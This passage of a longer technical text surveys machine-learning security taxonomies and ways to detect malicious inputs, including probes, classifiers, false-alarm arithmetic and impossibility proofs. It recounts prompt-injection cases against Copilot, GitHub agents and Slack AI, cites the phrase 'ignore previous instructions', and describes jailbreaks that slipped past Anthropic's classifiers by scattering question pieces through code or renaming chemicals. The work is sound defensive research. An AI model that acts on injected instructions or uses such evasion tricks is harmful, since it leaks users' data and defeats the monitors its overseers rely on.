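Two years later, the survey's lead author set the usual three-way division aside. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) went through the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder had proposed for secure computer systems in the 1970s. Under one of them, fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse whatever it has no reason to allow, but classifiers usually do the reverse. In his example, an insurer's model sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes or low risk. Given the records of someone whose only problem is short sight, it still has to choose one of the three.

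Papernot uses "integrity" in passing to mean correctness. This simple definition suits somebody who only wants to know whether to trust an answer. But it merges the three goals, since a tampered file, an adversarial example and an ordinary error all produce wrong answers. It also leaves out the unauthorised replacement, whose answers are as good as the approved filter's.

He points out that one category of failure in a model can cause another in the system around it. Suppose a network controller relies on a model to detect intrusions. An attacker who compromises the model's integrity by making it give wrong answers may stop the controller from working properly and take down the whole network, which is an availability failure.

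NIST's 2025 taxonomy keeps the established goals, with some changes. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker achieves:

- *Availability breakdown*: other people can't get timely and reliable use of the system. Besides poisoning, this includes energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that take a model unusually long to process.
- *Integrity violation*: the system performs badly against its intended objectives and produces what the attacker wants.
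- *Privacy compromise*: restricted information leaks, whether about the training data or about the model itself.
- *Misuse enablement*: somebody gets around restrictions that the owner placed on a generative model, for example by jailbreaking it. This category applies only to generative AI.

NIST's scheme counts both backdoors and evasion attacks, such as padding a malicious file, as integrity violations. Under the three goals for the model, padding exposes a lack of robustness rather than integrity, because the model is the one its owner approved and its training data were clean. Both classifications are reasonable, since NIST's is based on the attack's effect on the output and the other on which property the model lacked.

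NIST's division covers theft and leaks, which the three goals leave out, and it uses terms that security teams already know. Its main disadvantage is that one technique can appear in several places. The index lists direct prompt injection under all four headings, so a team that finds such a flaw still has to work out what an attacker could do with it. Because the taxonomy covers only attacks, it also omits non-malicious changes in the mail that ruin a filter's accuracy.

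### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act (2024) separates three properties that are close to the three goals. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use.

However, the words have different meanings there. Robustness in Article 15 is mainly resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for which the Act suggests backups and other fail-safe plans. Deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity, and the article lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Training a model to withstand adversarial examples, which machine learning researchers call robustness work, would therefore count as cybersecurity under the Act.

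| Failure | Which of the three goals fails | NIST taxonomy (2025) | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded malware gets through | Robustness | Integrity violation | Cybersecurity |
| Poisoned data plant a backdoor | Integrity | Integrity violation | Cybersecurity |
| Poisoned data cause false alarms everywhere | Integrity and predictive quality | Availability breakdown | Cybersecurity |
| A thief copies the weights | None | Privacy compromise | Cybersecurity |
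| A faulty scanner garbles files | Robustness | Not covered | Robustness |
| Honest mail changes and accuracy falls | Predictive quality | Not covered | Accuracy |

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date is for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts. The attachment filter would probably not count as high-risk, but a model that helps a recruiter choose between CVs would.

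NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) groups the properties differently again. It puts accuracy and robustness together under "valid and reliable", and covers adversarial examples and data poisoning under a separate heading, "secure and resilient". In the framework, robustness means maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances. Vassilev and colleagues say they take their concept of robustness from this framework, but their taxonomy mostly uses the word to mean withstanding attacks. Because NIST's own publications use the word differently, a requirement for a "robust" model needs to define it.

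Standards bodies differ on whether to separate the three. EN 304 223, from the European standards organisation ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI, arranged by stage of a system's life from design to disposal. It covers the supply chain, testing and monitoring but does not make integrity, robustness and quality separate goals. The international bodies ISO and IEC do separate them in ISO/IEC 25059 (2023), a quality model for AI systems that places correctness under functional suitability, robustness under reliability, and integrity under security. They also have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029, and guidance on security threats to AI, ISO/IEC 27090, which was still a draft in 2025. A company that follows only the security guidance could easily leave no one responsible for robustness and correctness.

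### Who tests what

The main practical reason to keep the goals apart is that different people have the access and skills to test them.

| Goal | Who is best placed to test it | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| File integrity | The team that runs the servers | The approved hashes and the signer's public key | Every time a server loads the model |
| Behavioural integrity | The team or supplier that trained the model | Records of where the training data came from | Before release |
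| Robustness | Testers who specialise in attacks | A stated set of changes and, ideally, a copy of the model | Before release, and when new attacks appear |
| Predictive quality | The organisation that uses the model | Trusted labels for a sample of its own inputs | Continuously |

If the company buys its filter, the supplier can sign the file and describe the training data, but it can't measure how well the filter works on the company's own mail. The company sees that mail but has no access to the training data. A contract that promises only a "secure" or "accurate" model doesn't make clear which of them has to do which test.

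Vague terms can also leave gaps in testing within one organisation. Suppose a manager reads that evasion is an integrity violation and gives "model integrity" to the server team. That team confirms that the hashes match and reports that integrity is fine, but nobody has tested whether padding a file lets it evade the model.

The division also helps the company diagnose failures. If a malicious attachment gets through, the company can first compare the hash of the running model with that of the approved one, which takes minutes. It can then remove the padding and run the file through the filter again. If the filter catches it, the likely problem is robustness. If the filter also misses similar files that nobody has altered, the problem is more likely to be predictive quality. If one string gets every kind of malware through, the company should suspect a backdoor and check who supplied the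 training files that contain that string.

The tests still have to cover the same version of the model. If the attack testers find a weakness and the company retrains the filter to fix it, the new filter is a different file, so the old signature no longer applies. The new filter may also flag more harmless mail than before, and any new training data could be poisoned. A certificate of robustness for version 7 and a good accuracy report for version 6 don't show that either version meets both targets.

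## Detecting malicious inputs: the task, the methods and the false alarms

A filter that meets its targets for integrity, robustness and predictive quality will still let some attacks through. If the robustness target is to catch 90% of malicious files even with the worst padding, one in ten may succeed. A company might therefore want a *detector*, a component that decides whether an input is malicious and whether to block, hold or report it. The attachment filter is already a malware detector, but a mail assistant is built for other tasks, so the company would have to add a detector to it.

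### The argument for detection

The usual argument for building detection into a deployed system has three premises:

1. Conventional controls let through any input that has a permitted form and comes from a permitted source.
2. Some of these inputs are harmful.
3. Only a component that judges an input's content can tell which ones.

The first premise is mostly right, since neither a firewall nor a format check examines the requests written in an email. How much this matters depends on who can send inputs. A mail assistant, for example, has to read messages from strangers.

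Real attacks support the second premise. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, list three prompt injections against commercial products, all delivered through channels open to the attackers. An attacker could get Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak internal data by emailing a user, who didn't have to click on anything. Text in a public GitHub issue led an agent to copy private data into a public pull request. A post in an open Slack channel caused Slack AI to reveal messages from private channels.

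The third premise is too strong, because a company can also use evidence other than content. It can open an attachment on an isolated machine and see whether the attachment starts encrypting files. It can treat a mail assistant's sudden attempt to forward a private document to an unknown address as suspicious, whatever the incoming email said. But such evidence doesn't help against a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The applicant is genuine and approving a CV is normal for the model, so a person or a program has to read the text.

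Even if all three premises hold, a detector separate from the main model can judge the content. Its owner can update it for new threats without retraining the main model, a benefit that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on detectors for language models, emphasises. An attacker also has to fool both the detector and the model. The main disadvantage is cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, estimates that checking every request with a second, equally capable model could double the cost of the service. The detector is usually also a machine learning model, so it too makes mistakes.

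The argument therefore supports detection somewhere in the system when strangers can supply inputs and a bad input can do serious damage. It is weaker for a system that can do little harm, because its owner may prefer to accept an occasional bad answer.

### Anomalous, malicious, misclassified and harmful inputs

People often use these four words as if they meant the same thing. An input is *anomalous* if it is unlike the training data, and *malicious* if somebody made or chose it to make the system fail or do harm. It is *misclassified* if the model gets it wrong, and *harmful* if it leads to actual damage. The attachment filter can meet each kind without the other three:

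| Kind | Example with none of the other three properties |
|---|---|
| Anomalous | The new office in Japan sends its first spreadsheet, and the filter correctly lets it through |
| Malicious | A criminal sends a well-known piece of malware, and the filter blocks it |
| Misclassified | The filter flags a second copy of a newsletter that nobody wanted to read |
| Harmful | A supplier mistypes a bank account number on an ordinary invoice. The filter correctly finds no malware, and the company pays a stranger |

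A detector for one kind of input will do poorly at finding another. If the company blocks every anomalous file, it will block the Japanese spreadsheet and let the well-known malware through.

Maliciousness is the hardest property to detect in an input because it depends on somebody's intention, which may leave no trace. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched a large public archive of web pages for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and found 27,860 matches, but only 12,075 (43%) were instructions aimed at AI systems. The rest included tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection.

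The real instructions also varied in purpose. Across all their sources, the researchers counted about 1,500 that tried to manipulate somebody's reputation, 4,000 that tried to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 that tried to identify automated visitors. A site owner may consider it a defence to tell AI systems to leave the text alone, but a company whose assistant stops halfway through a task might well call it an attack.

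Kale and Vishwanath define an injection, regardless of intent, as an instruction to an agent to do something other than what its user requested. An instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, doesn't count.

### Distance from the training data

The simplest detectors look for anomalies. For the attachment filter, such a detector could work like this:

1. Describe each training file by a list of numbers, such as its size and how often certain commands appear.
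2. For a new file x, find the k most similar training files and calculate the average distance s(x) to them.
3. Flag the file if s(x) exceeds a threshold t, chosen so that only 1% of recent harmless files exceed it.

Anomaly detection is older than modern machine learning. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces it to a 1980 report by James P. Anderson on intruders who use someone else's account. Anderson reasoned that such an intruder adds to the owner's normal activity, so unusual hours or volumes of data should reveal the intruder. The method works less well for incoming mail, because strangers have no normal behaviour to compare with. An attacker can also make a file less anomalous by copying text from approved programs into it.

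Some methods combine the distance with other information. Marshall and colleagues recommend one that uses a search for similar examples together with the model's confidence to help separate right predictions from wrong ones. This makes it more a detector of misclassified inputs than of unusual ones.

### Comparing an input with a simplified copy

Adversarial examples often depend on small details. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed removing such details and checking whether the model's answer changes. For a photograph, the detector could reduce each colour value from 256 possible levels to 8, so that a change of up to 8 steps usually disappears. It could also blur the picture slightly. It then runs the model on both versions and adds up the differences between the probabilities:

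score = Σ |f_k(x) − f_k(x̃)|

Here x̃ is the simplified copy and f_k is the probability the model gives to class k. Suppose the model gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a truck and a 10% chance of being a cat, but gives its simplified copy 15% and 85%. The score is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, out of a maximum of 2. For an unaltered photograph, the probabilities might change from 95% and 5% to 92% and 8%, for a score of 0.06.

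The company could apply the same idea to attachments by removing a file's unused bytes and running the filter again. If the filter's estimated probability that the file is malicious rises from 8% to 96%, somebody probably added those bytes to fool the filter. Harmless files with unused bytes should get similar scores both times, so the company wouldn't have to refuse every file that contains them.

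Marshall and colleagues describe a related check that hides the few features that most influenced the model's answer. This tends to change the answer on adversarial examples but usually not on natural inputs. All these checks rely on attacks being fragile. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that feature squeezing detected several known attacks, provided the attacker was unaware of the defence.

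### Reading the model's activations

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers as its input. Developers build one in four steps:

1. They collect harmful and harmless inputs and label them.
2. They run the main model on every input and save its activations.
3. They fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that p = σ(w·a + b) is close to 1 for harmful inputs and close to 0 for harmless ones. The expression w·a multiplies each activation in a by its weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.
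4. In use, they calculate p as the model runs, and raise an alarm if it passes a threshold.

Probes add little computation because the main model has already computed the activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe on all the layers of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate language model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

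The developers must also combine the token scores into one decision. Suppose a 10,000-token document contains 20 tokens of harmful text. If those tokens each score 5 and the others −2, the average is −1.99, almost the same as for a harmless document. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the highest score instead of the average in some of their probes. This picks up short harmful passages, but a single odd token can cause a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues reduce that risk by averaging scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that the probe needs consistent evidence across neighbouring tokens.

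Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. This may be true when attackers don't know that a probe is monitoring the activations, but Kale and Vishwanath cite work in which attackers who did know designed inputs that produced harmless-looking activations.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

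A separate classifier takes text as input instead of activations. The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used two such classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer while the main model was generating it and could stop a harmful answer partway. The developers wrote rules for what to allow and forbid, then used a language model to generate training examples from those rules.

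Separate classifiers for requests and answers missed some attacks. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and ask the model to put them together, so the request looked like ordinary code. They could also have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that had not read the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. Their safeguards then needed about 50% more compute, until they added screening that used less.

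### Watching one account's queries

Some attacks look harmless when each input is checked alone. An attacker who tries 10,000 ways of padding one piece of malware sends many nearly identical files, so a detector can look for such attacks by comparing each new file with the account's recent ones. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a community project on software security, recommends logging the user, date, time, input and output of each query and looking for suspicious patterns such as high frequency. It lists separate controls for anomalous inputs, evasion inputs and unwanted series of inputs.

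Marshall and colleagues suggest enforcing a minimum time between queries. With a ten-second delay, 10,000 attempts from one account would take about 28 hours. An attacker with 100 accounts would need only about 17 minutes, so the company would have to link the accounts, for example by the similarity of their files. Neither measure helps if the attacker tests files on a copy of the model and submits only the one that works.

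### Malicious or merely unusual?

In 2019, Microsoft reported that machine learning models were "largely unable to discern between malicious input and benign anomalous data". Microsoft was mainly concerned about training, where a system could come to trust malicious data if it was correctly formatted and there was enough of it.

Since then, developers have trained detectors on examples of attacks, but these detectors can learn incidental features of the examples instead of the attack itself. Kale and Vishwanath tested this with AgentDojo, a simulation in which agents handle banking, office work, Slack messages and travel bookings. Developers usually train a probe for prompt injection by comparing moments when an agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. Injections tend to occur at predictable points and make the text longer. As a result, a simple classifier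 that used only seven numbers describing position and length ranked an attack above a harmless moment 91% to 98% of the time.

The researchers then made comparisons with two harder kinds of harmless input. A "clean twin" was the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" had the injection's formatting but contained a harmless notice. They trained a second probe with both kinds among its harmless examples. The table shows the share of inputs that each probe flagged at the default threshold, as a median across six language models.

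| Input | Usual training, familiar applications | Improved training, familiar applications | Usual training, new applications | Improved training, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attacks in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

Microsoft's statement still describes the usual probe fairly well, because that probe flagged nearly as many harmless look-alikes as attacks. Training the probe on better examples largely fixed this in familiar applications. In new applications, the improved probe raised few false alarms but missed many plain-text attacks, although a lower threshold would catch more of them. The tests used one simulated environment and included no attackers who adapted to the probe.

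Better training can't always solve the problem, because a malicious request and a harmless one may use the same words. Kramár and colleagues point out that requests for help with a cyberattack closely resemble common and valuable requests from defenders. Someone who asks for a program that scans a network for a particular flaw may want to repair the flaw or exploit it.

### How many alarms are true

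Suppose a mail assistant receives 100,000 inputs a day, and attackers crafted 10 of them. A detector catches 90% of the crafted inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 0.9% of the alarms are true.

Catching all 10 attacks would raise this share only to 1.0%. To make half the alarms true, the company needs a false-positive rate f at which the 99,990 harmless inputs produce just 9 false alarms:

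f = 9 / 99,990 ≈ 0.009%

That is about 111 times lower than 1%, or one false alarm for every 11,000 harmless inputs.

Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999. He imagined a small network producing a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. He doubted that any detector could reach this rate while still catching at least half of the intrusions, and concluded that the limiting factor was false alarms rather than missed attacks. He also expected security staff to learn to ignore a detector whose alarms were usually false. In a footnote, he cited old security lore that the best time to get around an ordinary alarm system is during the day, when guards are less alert because they are used to false alarms.

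The answer depends heavily on how common attacks are. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 124,000. Their keyword search would miss injections with unusual wording, so the true rate is probably higher. Kale and Vishwanath assumed that 1% of an agent's inputs contained attacks, which they say is close to an estimate for CVs. The table shows results for the same detector at both rates.

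| Attacks per 100,000 inputs | Basis | Share of alarms that are true | False-positive rate at which half are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Roughly the estimate for CVs | 48% | 0.9% |
| 10 | The mail assistant above | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 0.8 | Injections found on web pages | 0.07% | 0.0007% |

The same detector could therefore be useful for a recruiter and nearly useless for an agent that browses the web.

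### Measuring the false-positive rate

Developers often report a score called AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless input. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 that caught none of 38 attack cases when its threshold was set for a 5% false alarm rate.

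The harmless inputs used to test a detector also have to resemble those it will receive in use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects an earlier false-positive rate for a detector of poisoned agent memory. The researchers had measured that rate on poisoned sessions in which the attack had failed. In 4,160 ordinary harmless sessions with 13 language models, the detector flagged 41.2%. The rate was 24.7% when agents could choose whether to consult their memory and 57.6% when they had to. Gao found a smaller discrepancy in one test, where thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases.

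False alarms also accumulate when a detector checks an agent many times during one task. If each check has an independent false-positive rate p, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In Gao's example, a 5% false alarm rate over ten checks gives a 40% chance of interrupting a harmless task. Even a 0.009% rate would interrupt about one harmless task in 220 if each task involved 50 checks.

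Very low rates are also expensive to verify. Suppose the company collects m independent harmless inputs and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. To be 95% confident that at most a share α of future harmless inputs will score higher, it needs

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

Gao calculates that 59 inputs are enough for α = 5%, and the same formula gives about 33,300 for α = 0.009%. The company can probably collect this many from a few days' mail, but somebody has to make sure none of them is an attack. The threshold might also be so high that the detector misses most attacks.

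### Rejecting, holding or logging

The cost of a false alarm depends on how the company responds. Suppose a wrongly rejected input costs $20 in lost work, two minutes of a reviewer's time costs $2, and a successful attack costs $10,000 on average. The table compares daily costs for the 100,000 inputs, assuming that reviewers are always right and delays cost nothing. It leaves out the tenth attack, which the detector misses however the company responds to alarms.

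| Response to an alarm | Cost with 1% false positives | Cost with 0.009% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the input | $20,000 | $180 |
| Hold it for review | About $2,000 | $36 |
| Let it through and log it | $90,000 | $90,000 |

Rejecting flagged inputs is cheaper than logging them if a successful attack costs more than 111 wrongly rejected inputs, or about $2,200 here. Holding them for review would take 34 hours of reviewers' time a day to examine 1,009 inputs and find nine attacks. Holding appears cheapest if reviewers catch all nine, but if they became careless and missed two, it would cost about $22,000, slightly more than rejecting everything the detector flagged.

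Rejection also lets attackers know immediately that a message failed, so they can try a variation. Logging doesn't alert them, and it helps investigators reconstruct an incident later. OWASP recommends recording which version of the model produced each output, since the same input may get a different answer after an update.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma for networks, where acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring signals makes the detector pointless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. The company could adapt the idea by logging an account's first alarm and holding its mail after a second. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per file, a harmless sender of ten files would have only a 0.4% chance of triggering two alarms if false alarms were independent. In practice they would probably cluster, because a customer who sends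 one unusual file is likely to send more.

Another compromise is to send flagged inputs to a second, more accurate detector instead of a person. If both detectors catch 90% of attacks, wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs and make independent mistakes, they jointly flag about eight attacks and ten harmless inputs a day. The second detector checks only about 1,000 inputs a day. But if the two share a weakness, such as flagging anything formatted like an instruction, the second will repeat most of the first's false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which makes a probe and a classifier the better pair.

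Their final system uses a probe to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier, whose score it combines with the probe's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the combined score would have led to refusals for 0.05%, or 50 in every 100,000. If only 10 of those 100,000 exchanges were attacks, at least 40 of the 50 refusals would be false alarms. Very few users would notice them, but a security team couldn't treat each refusal as proof of an attack.

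Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead. Inputs with low probe scores pass, those with high scores count as harmful, and a larger language model classifies the ones in between. In their tests, running the larger model about 8% of the time gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the larger model alone, although the margin of error was wide.

The second check still takes time. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that, at the default threshold in familiar applications, the usual probe would send 315,000 of every million agent inputs for a second check, while the improved one would send 74,000. At one second each, the checks would take 88 hours with the usual probe and 21 with the improved one. An agent also has to wait for the result before it acts on the input, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

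## How well detection can work: proofs and tests

The figures for the mail assistant's detector (90% of attacks caught, 1% of harmless inputs flagged) were assumptions. Researchers have proved some limits that apply to any detector, and developers have measured how well particular detectors work.

### Detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them

In 2022 Tramèr proved that detecting altered inputs and classifying them correctly are nearly equivalent tasks if computing time doesn't matter. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to flag a photograph as altered, whereas a classifier has to identify what it shows.

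In his definition, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a photograph x, for changes of size up to ε, if it meets two conditions:

- It gives the unaltered x the right label.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε of x.

The first condition rules out a detector that simply rejects everything.

Tramèr uses the detector to build an ordinary classifier, which has to answer every time. Given an input z, the classifier does the following:

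1. It runs the detector on z. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it.
2. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label.

Suppose z differs from x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts z, its label is right, because z is within ε of x. If the detector rejects z, the search always finds an accepted input, because the detector accepts x and x is within ε/2 of z. Any accepted input w that the search finds is within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x, so the label of w is also right.

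The classifier therefore labels x correctly under every change of up to ε/2. This holds for each photograph on which the detector is robust, so the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's at ε.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. To send a 0 or a 1 over a noisy line, a sender can transmit 000 or 111. The receiver can detect one or two wrong digits, because the result is neither 000 nor 111, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message, so that 010 becomes 000. In general, a code that can detect d errors can correct d/2 errors, rounded down. Unaltered photographs correspond to the valid messages, and the classifier searches for one nearby.

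The proof also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust to changes of ε/2, one can build a detector robust to changes of ε by rejecting any input if the classifier labels another input within ε/2 of it differently. However, this detector also rejects many unaltered inputs. In Hou and Liu's tests, for example, the model trained against changes of 8/255 was 65.71% accurate under changes of 4/255. Taking that figure at face value, a detector built from this model would be robust on 65.71% of photographs at 8/255, up from 43.10%. But it would also accept and correctly label only 65.71% of unaltered photographs, down from 84.07%.

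### The claims of 14 published detectors

Tramèr's classifier is impractical because it would have to search too many inputs. For a detector robust to changes of 8/255, the classifier would have to search changes of up to 4/255. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph could then take nine values, which makes about 10^2,931 possible inputs.

The construction helps check claims about detectors, because researchers know much more about how robust classifiers are than about how robust detectors are. Tramèr compared the robust accuracy implied by the results of 14 published detectors with that of the best classifiers at half the size of change. The table shows five of his comparisons. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are the image collections used in earlier tests, and "length" is straight-line distance.

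| Test and largest change | Robust accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best classifier at half that change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, length 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 20/255 per value | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet, length 1.0 (feature squeezing) | 67% | 54% |
| MNIST, 0.5 per value | 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier better than any that existed, in most cases by a wide margin, yet none of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough. At least one of the claims still looks implausible. The figure in the second row implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy against changes of 10/255, but the best model on RobustBench in April 2026 reached 73.71% against smaller changes of 8/255.

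Tramèr suspects that the claims were wrong, mainly because most of the developers had tested their detectors only against a fixed set of attacks. Detectors, including several of the 14, have often failed against adaptive attackers. One developer tried to adapt the attack, but allowed changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. No detector could truly withstand changes that large, so the attack must have been too weak.

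The theorem doesn't prove that any of these claims is false. A fast, robust detector could exist even if the matching classifier would always be too slow to be practical. Tramèr's suspicion also depends on his judgement that nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by letting it compute for longer on each input. Bartoldson and colleagues later gained robustness from more computing, but they used the extra computing for training, along with more data.

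Proofs that cover every possible classifier, however slow, carry over to detectors. In the constructed data of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% of examples right when an attacker can change each feature by 0.06. So a detector with 99% ordinary accuracy can be robust on at most 19% of examples when the attacker can change each feature by 0.12.

The theorem also applies only to measures of distance in which two changes of ε/2 add up to at most ε. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for a sticker on a photograph, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't have this property. Prompt injection has no suitable measure of distance, so the theorem gives little guidance about detectors for language models.

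### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An anomaly detector learns only from familiar inputs but must recognise unfamiliar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out when this is possible. They call the task learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest error its set of possible rules allows. It must do so whatever share of the inputs is unfamiliar.

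This fails when the two kinds of input overlap. Suppose that 10% of a company's usual attachments are blank forms, and so are 10% of the attachments from an unfamiliar source. The detector must either accept or reject blank forms. If 1% of all attachments come from the unfamiliar source, accepting blank forms causes errors on 0.1% of all attachments, and rejecting them causes errors on 9.9%. If 99% come from that source, the figures swap. The training examples are all usual attachments and look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which choice is better.

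Fang and colleagues prove this for any overlap, assuming the possible rules include one that makes no errors on familiar inputs and another that makes none on unfamiliar inputs. If the detector only has to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, the rules "accept everything" and "reject everything" satisfy this assumption.

Fang and colleagues also prove that learning can be impossible even without overlap. This result applies to rules of limited complexity, such as those a neural network of fixed size can represent, if a rule may accept infinitely many different inputs. Roughly speaking, unfamiliar inputs can lie anywhere that familiar ones don't, and a limited set of rules can't separate the two in every case. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) found that learning without overlap can fail even under a looser definition of success.

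These results rule out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input, but not one that works for a particular kind. Fang and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of familiar distributions, detection is learnable if a single rule performs close to the best possible on both the familiar inputs and all the unfamiliar inputs considered. Their example is images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style.

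A company may be able to rely on such a difference when it opens an office in Japan, but not when it is under attack, because attackers can create overlap deliberately, for example by copying text from approved programs into malware.

### Filtering requests and answers

A filter on a language model's answers has to judge what those answers mean. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why no such filter can be perfect.

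The first is Rice's theorem. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour belongs to a given category, unless the category includes all behaviours or none. A filter therefore can't identify every malicious program a model might write without ever being wrong. However, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't establish how often a filter would be wrong about programs that people actually request.

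Their second result covers answers of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer using any reversible rule that the user specifies.
- The user may know how to reverse the rule, and the filter doesn't know which rule it is.
- A rewritten version of a forbidden answer is also forbidden if the user can recover the original.

For any permitted answer A and any forbidden answer B, a reversible rule can swap the two, so a filter that receives A can't distinguish an ordinary A from an encoded B. To block B, the filter would have to forbid A as well, and by the same reasoning every other permitted answer. It can therefore only permit everything or forbid everything.

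This standard is so strict that a filter would have to block a weather forecast, because somebody might have a code in which the forecast means something else. Glukhov and colleagues point out that models often make mistakes when following complicated instructions, and that attackers usually don't know in advance which answers a filter permits. The proof also covers only filters that read answers. The user has to tell the model the rule somehow, and a filter that reads the request as well might detect it.

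*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on filters that read requests to a model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method for quickly locking a message so that unlocking it takes a set amount of computation. A powerful model may have time to unlock a message in a request and follow it, while a much faster filter can't distinguish that request from a harmless one.

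The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that harmless requests are varied enough, and that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings. Ball and colleagues also prove versions without the speed condition, in which the model has a cryptographic key that helps the attacker. Another of their theorems shows that a filter on answers can miss harmful ones even if it runs for longer than the model, if judging harm is difficult enough.

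All these proofs concern specially built models, which Ball and colleagues concede are contrived. They prove that filters outside a model can't protect every possible model. Their conclusion that such filters cannot make a model safe seems broader than that. Nobody has shown that the models people use today have this weakness. The results matter most to a company that doesn't trust the developer of its model, much like the proofs about undetectable backdoors, which Goldwasser also worked on.

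An activation probe reads the model's internal activations, so the theorem about requests doesn't apply to it. Whether probes work well has to be tested.

### Tests of classifiers

The most detailed published tests come from Anthropic, whose classifiers are meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The tests focus on universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that get a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks matter because a non-expert would need answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

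For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A fault in the surrounding software made one tester appear to succeed, because it passed on up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm.

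The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Anthropic therefore trained new classifiers on a narrower set of rules, about chemical weapons, and tested them automatically:

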